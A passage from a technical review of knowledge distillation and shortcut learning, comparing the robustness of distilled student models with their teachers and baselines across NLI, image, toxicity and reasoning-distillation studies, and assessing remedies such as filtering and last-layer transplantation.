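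DistilBERT and MiniLM learned from a teacher only during general pretraining, and Du and colleagues then fine-tuned them on ordinary labels. Their experiments on a remedy include a cleaner test, which uses a teacher during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned MiniLM from the same starting weights either on the true labels alone or mostly on soft labels from a fine-tuned BERT-base. The soft labels raised its HANS score from 51.4% to 53.7% and its scores on the two symmetric FEVER sets from 53.4% to 56.5% and from 60.7% to 61.0%, but made little difference on PAWS. For the BERT with 40% of its weights removed, they raised the HANS score from 54.7% to 56.2%.

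In this comparison, distillation reduced shortcut use. The reduction was small and based on only three runs, but it was the opposite of what we would expect if compression increased shortcut use.

Du and colleagues' remedy corrects for the difficulty of each example. They measure how much an example's loss varies between five pruned versions of BERT-base, and treat examples with little variation as easy. They then soften the teacher's probabilities most on the easy examples, raising each probability to a power d below 1 and rescaling. This is equivalent to using a temperature of 1/d for that example, up to 2 on MNLI. The student is therefore trained to be less confident on examples where a shortcut works. MiniLM's HANS score rose to 57.8%, close to BERT-base's 59.8%, and its MNLI accuracy did not fall.

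### Five sizes of teacher and student

The broadest comparison is *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, 2025). It covers two families of text models (BERT and T5) and two of image models (ResNet and vision transformers), each in five sizes from tiny to large. The tiny BERT has 2 layers and the large one has 24. Models of each size taught students of the same size and every smaller size, which makes 15 teacher-student pairs per family.

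The models were trained on MNLI, Quora Question Pairs, Waterbirds and CelebA, either in the ordinary way or with one of eight debiasing methods, including a product of experts that uses a tiny BERT's mistakes and a method that retrains only an image model's last layer. Every distilled student had a baseline of the same size, trained with the same method but without a teacher. The text models were tested for shortcuts on HANS and PAWS, and the image models were evaluated by worst-group accuracy. Each experiment was run three times.

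Students did worse than larger teachers on both ordinary and shortcut tests. They agreed with their teachers more often when the two were close in size, and more often on ordinary examples than on shortcut tests. Tiny students lost the most robustness. But with the largest teachers, students mostly lost more ordinary accuracy than robustness, so the gap between the two scores usually narrowed.

Cheng and colleagues also conclude that a bigger teacher can make a tiny student worse. With ordinary training, replacing a medium teacher with a base one raised the spurious gap from 6.5 to 8.1 points. But these figures appear to be differences between the student's gap and the teacher's, which the accompanying chart plots. That difference would grow if the bigger teacher were more robust, even if the student's gap stayed the same. A tiny student may also have a small gap just because it is poor at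 the ordinary task. The student's own score on the shortcut test would show whether the bigger teacher made it worse.

### With and without a teacher

For text models, distillation improved ordinary accuracy but didn't pass on the teacher's robustness. Accuracy on HANS and PAWS, where the shortcut fails, changed by no more than about a point in either direction. Cheng and colleagues call the undistilled models less biased because their spurious gap is smaller, but the distilled models' gap is wider mainly because they do better on ordinary examples.

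Image models fared worse. This table shows how many points higher the undistilled baseline's worst-group accuracy was, averaged over both image families, both datasets and the training methods:

| Teacher size | Tiny student | Small student | Medium student | Base student | Large student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 0.5 | | | | |
| Small | 1.6 | 0.6 | | | |
| Medium | 3.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | | |
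| Base | 7.5 | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.3 | |
| Large | 1.9 | 4.3 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.5 |

The baseline did better in 13 of the 15 pairs, by two points on average. The losses on images are clearly larger than those on text, although Cheng and colleagues describe the results as similar. Most of the harm came from base-size teachers. It is unclear why these would be worse than large ones. Chance may play a part, since CelebA's smallest test group has only 180 photographs, but it is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

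Cheng and colleagues suspect that a student has trouble learning from a debiasing method and a teacher at once. They also point out that distilled models are more confident than undistilled ones. But higher confidence alone can't lower accuracy, because accuracy depends only on which answer gets the highest probability.

### Inside the student

To find out where students depart from their teachers, Cheng and colleagues compared the models' layers using centered kernel alignment. In its linear form, this is

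CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y hold the two layers' activations for the same examples, with one row per example and each column's average subtracted. The norm ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. A value of 1 means the layers represent the examples the same way apart from rotation and scale, and 0 means their activations are uncorrelated.

A student's early, middle and late layers resembled the corresponding layers of its teacher on ordinary examples, but the middle and late layers resembled them less on the shortcut tests. The student therefore matches the teacher's processing best on the kind of data in the transfer set. This doesn't explain why the student's answers differ from the teacher's, since having fewer layers could cause both the different representations and the different answers.

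They also estimated how much each attention head and each feed-forward layer, which processes one word at a time, contributed to the output. The teacher's attention heads tended to raise the logit in question, whereas those of both the distilled student and the undistilled baselines lowered it, so this reversal is not specific to distillation. The two kinds of small model differed mainly in their feed-forward layers: baselines relied heavily on the last one, while distilled students relied more on these layers in general. The analysis does not show that this difference affects shortcut use.

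### Three remedies and an arithmetic problem

Cheng and colleagues tried three ways to make robustness easier to pass on. In data augmentation, teacher and student both train on better data, which means filtered synthetic sentence pairs for text and group-balanced sets for images. In iterative distillation, a large model teaches the next size down, which teaches the next, until the student is small enough. The last remedy starts the student from the teacher's weights, or from its first few layers if the student is smaller. The table gives average differences in points, so lower is better:

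| Comparison | Method | Ordinary accuracy | Shortcut-test accuracy | Spurious gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student and teacher | Plain distillation | 5.1 | 7.3 | 12.7 |
| | Data augmentation | 2.3 | 5.4 | 8.2 |
| | Iterative distillation | 3.6 | 5.9 | 9.9 |
| | Teacher's weights | 4.7 | 6.5 | 11.5 |
| Student and baseline | Plain distillation | 1.4 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| | Data augmentation | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
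| | Iterative distillation | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| | Teacher's weights | 1.3 | 0.7 | 2.0 |

In the comparison with teachers, the last column doesn't follow from the other two. If a student loses 5.1 points on ordinary examples and 7.3 on the shortcut test, its gap widens by 2.2 points, not 12.7. Averaging absolute differences, so that gains and losses can't cancel, doesn't explain the discrepancy, because the average change in the gap could then be at most 12.4 points, the sum of the other two averages. The columns must therefore cover different models or tests, or use a different calculation. Until it is clear how Cheng and colleagues averaged them, the reported 4.5-point improvement in the gap from data augmentation means little.

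The figures in the baseline comparison do agree, apart from rounding, if distillation raises ordinary accuracy by 1.4 points and lowers shortcut-test accuracy by 0.7. If these estimates are right, the students score 7.3 points below their teachers on the shortcut tests but only 0.7 below their baselines, so distillation would account for about a tenth of the lost robustness.

Better data gives the largest improvement in every column, as expected if the dataset is the source of the shortcut. But the table contains only differences, which would also shrink if a remedy made the teacher worse. Group-balanced image data also requires someone to identify and label the spurious feature, which is often difficult.

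### Does a debiased teacher pass on its robustness?

Lee and Lee (2023), in *Debiased Distillation by Transplanting the Last Layer*, debiased only the teacher. They trained it with group DRO and then distilled it on the original skewed data. On Waterbirds and CelebA a ResNet-50 taught a ResNet-18, and on CivilComments, the dataset of toxic comments, BERT taught DistilBERT. Worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs for the students, was:

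| Model | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased teacher | 90.8% | 90.7% | 78.9% |
| Student without teacher, ordinary training | 33.8% | 44.1% | 57.5% |
| Student without teacher, group DRO | 81.1% | 86.4% | 77.3% |
| Student with soft and true labels, equal weight | 67.9% | 62.0% | 69.1% |
| Student with soft labels only | 84.9% | 84.4% | 74.0% |

Lee and Lee stress that distillation from a debiased teacher can still produce a biased student, which happened when students also used the true labels. Students trained without those labels recovered most of the teacher's advantage over ordinary training, and on Waterbirds they even beat a student debiased directly.

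True labels, though correct, may do harm because they push the student toward complete confidence on the 95% of photographs where the background gives the right answer, and relying on the background is the easiest way to get there. A debiased teacher's confidence should depend more on how clearly the bird is visible, which the student can't predict from the background. The skewed data also contain 240 photographs in which bird and background disagree. The experiment with digits pasted on every photo had no such exceptions, and students of excellent teachers failed.

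Lee and Lee also report that worst-group accuracy on MNLI fell from 78.8% for the teacher to 46.2% for a student. This drop is weak evidence about shortcuts, because the student's average accuracy was only 57.5%. Du and colleagues got 82.3% with DistilBERT on the same task, so something probably went wrong in the students' training.

These results seem to conflict with those of Cheng and colleagues, who found that a teacher adds almost nothing to a text model's robustness and often hurts an image model's, though most of their baselines were already debiased. A debiased teacher can replace debiasing the student, so it helps much less when the student is debiased the same way anyway.

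A smaller student usually still falls short of a debiased teacher. In *Adaptive Group Robust Ensemble Knowledge Distillation*, Kenfack, Aïvodji and Kahou (2024) attribute this to capacity, because students the same size as their teachers had smaller differences between groups. In *Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance*, Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2022) argue from theory that a teacher's accurate probabilities within each class matter more than its accuracy on its worst class, so the most robust teacher isn't necessarily the best one.

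### Rare groups and the teacher's mistakes

Distillation can also make a student worse than its baseline on groups that the teacher handles badly. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher's pet*, measured average accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and accuracy on each model's ten worst classes. The figures are changes in points relative to an undistilled student:

| Teacher | Student | All classes | Ten worst classes |
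|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | +0.39 | −0.43 |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-34 | +0.39 | −2.05 |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | −0.09 | −1.00 |
| ResNet-34 | ResNet-34 | +0.42 | −2.60 |
| ResNet-34 | ResNet-18 | +0.15 | −3.60 |
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | −0.13 | −3.80 |

Ten ImageNet classes have only 500 test images in total, so a change of one or two points could be chance, but all six changes are negative. The loss also occurs when teacher and student are the same size, so a difference in capacity can't fully explain it.

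Lukasik and colleagues trace a student's poor performance on some classes to confident errors by the teacher. They measure the teacher's margin, which is the probability it gives the correct class minus the highest probability it gives any other class, averaged over test images. On a version of the CIFAR-100 image dataset in which some classes are rare, they sorted the classes into ten buckets by the teacher's accuracy. The teacher's average margin was negative in five buckets, and the student generally did even worse than the teacher in those five. The student never saw these test images in training, but it had learned to imitate the teacher in general, including on images where the teacher is wrong.

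Distillation doesn't always hurt accuracy on rare classes. It improved accuracy on the worst class by 3.3 points on the ordinary CIFAR-100 and by 4.4 points on a skewed version of the simpler CIFAR-10. It does harm when the classes are hard enough for the teacher to fail on them.

Lukasik and colleagues found a similar pattern in census data, where the task is to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. They distilled a forest of 500 decision trees into a single student tree. The student's balanced accuracy, which weights both income labels equally, rose by 3.1 points. Its accuracy on Asian and Pacific Islander men fell by 5.9 points for those with low incomes but rose by 19.6 points for those with high incomes. The student had mostly become more likely to predict a high income, so this isn't good evidence that distillation is worse for some ethnic groups.

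They also repeated the process, using each student as the next teacher. On the skewed CIFAR-100, accuracy on the ten worst classes was 3.0% without distillation, 0.9% after one round and 0% after two. The iterative distillation that Cheng and colleagues propose as a remedy might therefore compound a teacher's errors. However, the CIFAR models stayed the same size, while the proposed remedy uses extra rounds to avoid large jumps in size.

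A simple correction gives the teacher less weight on classes where its margin is small, and no weight where its average margin is negative. With a ResNet-50 as both teacher and student, this raised accuracy on ImageNet's ten worst classes from 22.0% with plain distillation to 23.2%, close to the undistilled model's 23.6%.

Groups that conflict with a shortcut are often rare, as some classes are, and a biased teacher gets them wrong with high confidence. Lukasik and colleagues' results on classes suggest that such a teacher could make its student perform worse than it would have without a teacher.

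### How temperature changes the student

The temperature helps determine how much of the teacher's behavior the student picks up. In *What's Left After Distillation?*, Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024) trained five teachers, five undistilled students and five distilled students at each temperature. They tested whether accuracy on each class, relative to the model's overall accuracy, differed between the sets. For a ResNet-18 that learned ImageNet from a ResNet-50, the results were:

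| Temperature | Accuracy | Classes that differ from baseline | Classes that differ from teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.9% | 77 | 314 |
| 5 | 69.9% | 190 | 218 |
| 10 | 70.8% | 408 | 86 |

As the distillation temperature rises, the student's strengths and weaknesses across classes become less like the baseline's and more like the teacher's. The test has a 5% false-positive rate, so about 50 of the 1,000 classes would appear to differ by chance alone. By this test, the student trained at a temperature of 2 is therefore barely distinguishable from the baseline, and the student trained at 10 is almost as close to the teacher as the first is to the baseline.

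Distillation can reduce the difference in a small model's error rates between groups. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou trained BERT-base as the teacher and DistilBERT as the student to detect toxic posts, and compared posts that mention gender with posts that don't. They measured the equalized odds difference, which is the larger of two differences between the groups, one in the share of toxic posts detected and the other in the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged. It was 1.6 points for the teacher and 4.8 for the student trained without distillation. The distilled student had a difference of 4.4 points at a temperature of 1 and 1.3 at a temperature of 9, while its accuracy hardly changed. For mentions of race, the student's difference fell from 6.4 points without distillation to 3.0 at a temperature of 9.

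A classifier that treats a mention of gender as a sign of toxicity would flag more harmless posts that mention gender, so these results suggest that distillation reduced a shortcut. They don't prove it, because the posts in the two groups may differ in other ways. On image data, the benefit also disappeared at temperatures of 20 and above, where the soft labels are almost uniform.

### Size or distillation?

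In the studies that report all three scores, the student's shortfall can be split into the effects of the smaller model and of distillation:

| Measure | Teacher | Baseline | Distilled student | Baseline − teacher | Student − baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, BERT-base to MiniLM | 59.8 | 51.4 | 53.7 | −8.4 | +2.3 |
| Waterbirds worst group, ordinary baseline | 90.8 | 33.8 | 84.9 | −57.0 | +51.1 |
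| Waterbirds worst group, debiased baseline | 90.8 | 81.1 | 84.9 | −9.7 | +3.8 |
| CelebA worst group, debiased baseline | 90.7 | 86.4 | 84.4 | −4.3 | −2.0 |
| CivilComments worst group, debiased baseline | 78.9 | 77.3 | 74.0 | −1.6 | −3.3 |

The students in these rows used mostly or only soft labels. The 57-point difference for the ordinary Waterbirds baseline reflects both the lack of debiasing and the smaller network, so that row is better evidence of how much a good teacher can help than of the effect of size.

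There is good evidence that students are less robust than their teachers. The loss appears in every row, both in the compressed versions of BERT-base and across the model families that Cheng and colleagues tested. Most of it seems to come from the student's smaller size and weaker pretraining. Abbasi also attributed most of the extra reliance on a shortcut that was 90% reliable to size, in an experiment on network traffic where pretraining played no part.

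Distillation itself usually has a smaller effect, which can be helpful or harmful. It tends to help when the teacher does better than the baseline on the affected group, as with toxic posts that mention gender, and to hurt when the teacher is confidently wrong on that group. In the image results of Cheng and colleagues, however, distilled students did worse than the baselines despite having more robust teachers. Those results are averages over ordinary training and debiasing methods that a teacher could interfere with. Separate results for ordinary training would show whether distillation increases reliance on backgrounds or only interferes with debiasing.

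## Small models trained on a large model's labels, text and reasoning

Soft labels require the teacher's probabilities, which companies that sell access to large language models often don't provide. Even when the probabilities are available, the teacher and student may split text into different pieces, so their predictions don't line up. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) gives these two obstacles as the reason most students of reasoning models learn from text written by the teacher.

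A large language model can teach a small one by labeling existing texts, writing new examples, supplying written reasoning, or scoring the small model's own attempts word by word. The last method, called on-policy distillation, uses the large model's probabilities, so it usually requires an open model. Shortcuts can enter at a different point in each method.

### Labels for existing texts

The labels can introduce a shortcut if the large model's mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose 10% of its labels are wrong at random. The correct label is still the most common one for every kind of text, so a student with enough examples can learn the task. But if all the mistakes come from labeling sentence pairs with high word overlap as entailment, the student will learn the overlap heuristic as part of the task. A test set labeled by the same model won't reveal the problem, because it contains the same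 kind of mistakes.

Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, trained RoBERTa-base either on human labels or on labels from two sizes of Qwen2.5, a general-purpose model. The table shows accuracy followed by macro-F1, which weights rare and common classes equally. Each figure is an average over five runs.

| Task | Human labels | Labels from 3B model | Labels from 7B model |
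|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.8 / 93.8 | 93.3 / 93.3 | 93.0 / 92.9 |
| Product categories | 96.3 / 96.2 | 66.1 / 66.6 | 92.7 / 92.9 |
| Political manifestos | 83.6 / 79.4 | 66.0 / 41.9 | 71.5 / 60.6 |
| Offensive tweets | 91.1 / 75.2 | 86.9 / 65.2 | 83.9 / 56.5 |

On manifestos and tweets, where some classes are rare, macro-F1 fell more than accuracy. Lu and Smith examined the errors by hand and found that Qwen2.5 and the RoBERTa models trained on its labels both did badly on the rare classes. More training data brought little improvement after a certain point. They explain this by splitting the student's error into two parts:

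error ≈ KL(P ‖ P_L) + E[KL(P_L ‖ Q)]

P is the true distribution of labels, P_L the large model's and Q the student's. More examples reduce only the second part.

Lu and Smith tried two ways of finding bad labels and replacing them with human ones. Replacing the labels that the 7B model was least certain about didn't improve accuracy on manifestos or tweets. Replacing those that changed when the prompt contained different examples raised accuracy to 81.6% on manifestos and 89.2% on tweets. But neither method would catch a shortcut from pretraining that produced the same confident label whatever the prompt.

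*Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (2024) warns that a classifier trained on GPT-4's labels would magnify such biases instead of offsetting them. A single model is likely to repeat the same mistakes, whereas human annotators with different backgrounds may make different ones.

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found that 6% to 21% of the human labels in existing datasets were wrong, and that language models labeled about as well as traditional annotators or better. Qwen2.5 3B and 7B are also weak annotators by current standards. Labeling existing text avoids one source of artifacts, because nobody wrote the text to fit a label. Lu and Smith's comparison with human labels is fair, but they didn't test for shortcuts, so the errors on rare classes are only indirect evidence of shortcuts.

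### Artifacts in generated inference data

When a large model writes the examples as well as the labels, its recurring word choices can become artifacts. Researchers have tested this with SNLI, an older dataset that crowdworkers wrote much like MNLI, but with photo captions as premises.

In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), Proebsting and Poliak gave the SNLI crowdworkers' instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, and each model wrote about 134,000 training hypotheses. BERT, trained on the hypotheses alone, got 72% right on SNLI but between 86% and 96% on the data from the language models. The paper extends their earlier *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024).

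In a sample of 300 pairs from each source, Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels and 93% of SNLI's. Checking whether labels are correct is therefore not enough to find artifacts.

Repetition in a large model's text can introduce artifacts. For a caption about two women hiking, a crowdworker wrote a contradiction that put them in a living room, while GPT-4 wrote one that had them swimming in a pool. The word "swimming" occurs about 16,000 times in GPT-4's hypotheses, 92% of the time in a contradiction, and roughly a third of its contradictions mention swimming. The prompt can also introduce artifacts. In Llama 2's data, "someone" and "catch" were signs of a neutral hypothesis, and both words appeared in the prompt's example of one.

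A classifier trained on SNLI's hypotheses alone labeled 88% of GPT-4's hypotheses correctly, a higher accuracy than it reached on SNLI itself. GPT-4's artifacts therefore resemble those of human writers but are more consistent. GPT-4 had not simply copied SNLI, since its hypotheses shared few words with the ones people wrote for the same captions.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* argues for comparing an NLI model's accuracy with that of a hypothesis-only model rather than with chance. By that standard, a dataset with a hypothesis-only accuracy of 96% leaves only four points in which a model can demonstrate inference. Such data should also be worse for small models. In the two-cue example, a model that reads the real feature correctly 80% of the time would override a shortcut that is right 72% of the time but follow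 one that is right 90% of the time.

Proebsting and Poliak showed that the generated pairs contain a shortcut, but they didn't train a full inference model on the pairs, so they didn't measure how much a student would use it. They also studied unfiltered text, whereas many projects filter what a model writes.

### Filtering by z-statistic

Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, show that generated data can reduce shortcut use if a filter removes the correlations. For each feature, such as a word in the hypothesis, they measure how far its labels depart from an even split:

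z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

n is the number of examples with the feature, p̂ the share of them that have a given label, and p₀ the share expected without a correlation, which is 1/3 for three labels.

If 90 hypotheses contain "nobody" and 60 of them are contradictions, p̂ is 0.67 and z is 6.7. With only 9 hypotheses and 6 contradictions, p̂ is the same but z is 2.1, because a sample that small could be lopsided by chance. If "nobody" is among the features with the highest z for contradiction, the filter rejects any new contradiction that contains it but still accepts entailed and neutral examples. Once it has accepted 90 of these, 60 of the 180 examples with "nobody" are contradictions and z is zero. By the same formula, "swimming" in GPT-4's contradictions has a z of about 159. The most frequent giveaway for contradiction in the human-written sample of the same size, "sleeping", has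 a z of about 45.

Wu and colleagues generated the examples with a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on SNLI or MNLI. The filter covered single words, word pairs, sentence length, word overlap and the predictions of a hypothesis-only BERT. It rejected about 85% of the SNLI-style examples, so adding them unfiltered would have strengthened the artifacts. They therefore trained the generator further to avoid examples the filter would reject. They also used RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on the original data, to discard examples with doubtful labels.

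Adding the filtered examples to MNLI raised RoBERTa-base's HANS accuracy from 71.2% to 76.2%, averaged over five runs. The standard error of that difference is about 1.5 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. RoBERTa-large improved from 75.7% to 78.7%, and BERT-base from 54.4% to 62.6%. When Wu and colleagues also filtered the original MNLI examples, BERT-base reached 67.7%, but its ordinary accuracy fell by about a point.

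These comparisons are with models of the same size trained on the original human-written data, but the new training set was almost twice as large, which may account for part of the gain. RoBERTa-large may also have discarded some correctly labeled examples that go against a shortcut, because it also relies on that shortcut. The filter can only remove correlations that someone has listed.

### Training with explanations

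A written explanation could direct a student to the real feature. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested this with human-written explanations, so a teacher model's errors could not affect the results. They fine-tuned two sizes each of T5, BART and GPT-2, with 140 million to 774 million parameters, training some models to give only the label and others to give the label followed by an explanation.

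On SNLI, explanations made BART and GPT-2 more robust when there was little training data. With more data, explanations made most models worse on some of the tests. They made both T5 models worse on HANS regardless of the amount of data. Explanations generally helped the larger model in each family more, or harmed it less. They may therefore help least in small models, which need the most help. The results on commonsense questions were more mixed, and many of the gains were no larger than their standard errors.

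The effect of the explanations depended on their content. With 1,000 SNLI examples, explanations raised BART-large's accuracy by 2.0 points on test cases where common artifacts are misleading. Shuffling them, so that each was paired with a different example, lowered it by 2.5 points. On commonsense questions, explaining why the right answer was right raised overall accuracy by 2.2 points, while explaining why the other answers were wrong lowered it by 4.1 points.

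The models gave the label before the explanation, so the explanation could affect an answer only through what they had learned in training. Reasoning models write their reasoning before the answer, so the answer can depend on it.

### Reasoning that doesn't determine the answer

In reasoning distillation, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's written reasoning and answers. Developers usually train the student only on examples where the teacher's answer is correct. According to *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026), training on long reasoning from models such as DeepSeek-R1 has become the main approach for small students.

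Shortcuts can go unnoticed because developers check the answer but not the reasoning. A teacher may reach the right answer by a shortcut and write a plausible justification. A student can also learn to predict the answer directly from the question and generate the reasoning separately. *SCOTT* (2023) calls this a reasoning shortcut and tries to prevent it by training the student to change its answer when the reasoning supports a different one.

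*Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (Xie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a model's reasoning supported its own answer. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figure was 86.9% for the GPT-3.5-Turbo teacher and 67.9% for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 student. With ChatGPT as the judge, the gap was much smaller (86.6% against 80.5%). Training the student to correct faulty reasoning, and giving more weight to examples whose reasoning fit the answer, raised the student's figure to 78.5% with GPT-4 as the judge. The main comparison doesn't include a student trained only on answers, so it can't show whether learning from reasoning makes shortcuts more or less likely.

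Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, did include such a baseline. They used simple rules to write two reasoning steps for each question, one naming the type of question and one quoting the relevant facts. In another version, both steps were deliberately wrong but the final answer was still right. Accuracy on the final answers was:

| Task | Student | Answers only | Correct reasoning | Wrong reasoning |
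|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp (events at the same time) | Qwen3 1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| | Llama 3.2 1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO (search queries) | Qwen3 1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| | Llama 3.2 1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI (short stories) | Qwen3 1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| | Llama 3.2 1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Training on correct reasoning clearly beat training on answers alone only for Qwen3 on MARCO. Training on wrong reasoning did better than training on correct reasoning in three of the seven rows of results. In one example, a student model quoted the wrong job from a person's career but still named the right employer.

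A student trained on wrong reasoning has to ignore it to answer correctly, so that condition alone doesn't show what normally happens. Students trained on correct reasoning provide better evidence. On CoTemp, Llama 3.2 1B found the right facts for 79% of the questions but answered only 40% correctly, so for at least 39% of the questions it found the right facts but did not give a fully correct answer.

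The rules behind these steps are much simpler than a real teacher's reasoning. Bhambri and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on CoTemp produced the most accurate students in all but one case, but readers found it the hardest to follow, so reasoning that helps a student isn't necessarily a good explanation for people.

Students can also copy the length of a teacher's reasoning without learning when a problem needs more of it. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared the length of models' reasoning with the time people took on the same problems. The average correlation was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.34 for six students trained on its output, which had 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. For ordinary instruction-tuned models of the same sizes as the students, it was 0.53. The students used about 2.4 times as many tokens (words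 or parts of words) per correct answer as the instruction-tuned models.

This supports the idea that students learn the form of reasoning more easily than its content, but it isn't evidence that they learned a shortcut. The students were 90.0% accurate, against 85.7% for the instruction-tuned models, so they had learned something useful. The instruction-tuned models also aren't a baseline trained on human answers to the same problems.

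Some evidence suggests that students learn more than form. In *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), after a 3-billion-parameter student was trained on a 7-billion-parameter teacher's reasoning, it focused its attention on more of the same key sentences as the teacher. This doesn't show that the student's answers depend on those sentences. Testing that would require changing the sentences and checking whether the answers change.

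### Spurious signals in on-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher evaluates every token. For token yₜ, with input x and the text so far y₍<t₎, the difference between the two models is

Aₜ = log q(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) − log p(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)

where q is the student's probability and p the teacher's. Training makes a token less likely when Aₜ is positive and more likely when it is negative. Since the student makes its own mistakes, the teacher can correct them directly. But if a shortcut gives the right answer to every training question, the student may never make the mistake that would expose it.

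The teacher may also assign higher probability to certain phrases whatever the question. Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Teachers Mislead*, call the resulting corrections spurious signals. They look for these signals by recalculating Aₜ without the prompt, keeping only the text the student has written so far. A small change in Aₜ suggests that the correction doesn't depend on the input.

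Suppose the student gives a word a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, so Aₜ is 2.3. If both probabilities stay nearly the same when the prompt is removed, the teacher would discourage that word for almost any question. If both models give it 20% without the prompt, Aₜ falls to zero, so the correction depends on the question or image. The method ignores a token only if removing the prompt changes Aₜ little and Aₜ is large. It keeps tokens with a small Aₜ because small corrections do little harm.

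The table shows average scores on three sets of benchmarks. The student had 1.7 billion parameters for mathematics and 2 billion for the visual tasks.

| Benchmarks | Student before training | Ordinary on-policy distillation | Spurious signals removed | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 12.4 | 28.5 | 30.4 | 62.4 |
| Visual understanding | 46.5 | 50.5 | 54.0 | 70.0 |
| Visual reasoning | 55.2 | 60.4 | 63.5 | 75.6 |

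The spurious signals largely disappeared early in training in mathematics but persisted in the visual tasks. Part of the gain may come from removing extreme corrections. On a set of geometry problems, ignoring tokens with a large Aₜ, whether or not they depended on the input, raised the score from 67.2 to 69.8. Ignoring random tokens raised it to 67.6, and the full method raised it to 72.2.

A correction that doesn't depend on the prompt can still be right. If the student has already copied a number from the question, the teacher can check later uses of that number without the question. In a sample from the visual understanding tasks, 60% of the ignored tokens were content words that had already appeared in the student's answer.

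More importantly, the method can't detect most of the shortcuts studied in images and sentence pairs. If a teacher identifies a bird by the water behind it, its corrections still depend on the photograph. They would change when the photograph is removed, so the method would keep them. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) instead estimates whether each correction makes a right answer more likely, and finds that the teacher helps most on attempts that fail. That measure is more relevant, but a shortcut can also lead to right answers on the training questions.

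### The missing comparison

Few of these studies have both an equal-size baseline trained on human data and a test on which the shortcut fails:

| Study | Student learns from | Equal-size baseline trained without the added material | Test for dataset shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and Smith | Labels | Yes | No |
| Proebsting and Poliak | Written examples | Only for hypothesis-only classifiers | Hypothesis-only accuracy |
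| Wu and colleagues | Written examples | Yes | HANS and others |
| Ross and colleagues | Human explanations | Yes | HANS and others |
| Xie and colleagues | Reasoning | Not in the main comparison | No |
| Bhambri and colleagues | Reasoning | Yes | No |
| Hu and colleagues | Reasoning | No, only instruction-tuned models | No |
| Jiang and colleagues | Scores for its own attempts | No | No |

The two studies with both a full baseline and a shortcut test used GPT-2 and human-written explanations, so they are weak evidence about students of current large models. Studies without a full baseline can't show that a student's failure came from its teacher. Training the same small model once on SNLI and once on GPT-4's version of it, then testing both on HANS, would provide that comparison for examples written by a large model.

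## Distillation methods designed to block shortcuts

Several research groups have changed distillation to stop students from learning shortcuts. Some change the weight of each training example or teacher. Others change what the student has to match, or add something for it to avoid. These methods can also help explain why students learn shortcuts, because if changing one part of distillation removes a shortcut, that part affected whether the student learned it. They are more targeted than the remedies that Cheng and colleagues tried, such as better training data or distilling in several steps. But they are more complicated, so they are worth using only if they work better than debiasing the small model directly.

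### Transplanting the teacher's last layer

A classifier's last layer turns the features computed by the earlier layers into logits. Retraining only this layer on balanced data can make an ordinary network much more robust, which suggests that it plays a large part in shortcut use. Lee and Lee therefore copy a debiased teacher's last layer into the student and freeze it. The rest of the student learns to reproduce the features that this layer receives in the teacher, by minimizing

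E[w(x) · ‖Π(φ_S(x)) − φ_T(x)‖²]

φ_S and φ_T are the student's and teacher's features, and Π is a small added module that makes their sizes match. The weight w(x) is higher for examples that an ordinary model of the student's size gets wrong, similar to the product of experts with TinyBERT.

Lee and Lee tested the two components separately, with a weight of 50 for the misclassified images. Worst-group accuracy was:

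| Student | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels only | 84.9% | 84.4% |
| Soft labels, with upweighting | 86.3% | 89.1% |
| Transplanted layer | 71.4% | 89.0% |
| Transplanted layer, with upweighting | 87.5% | 89.5% |

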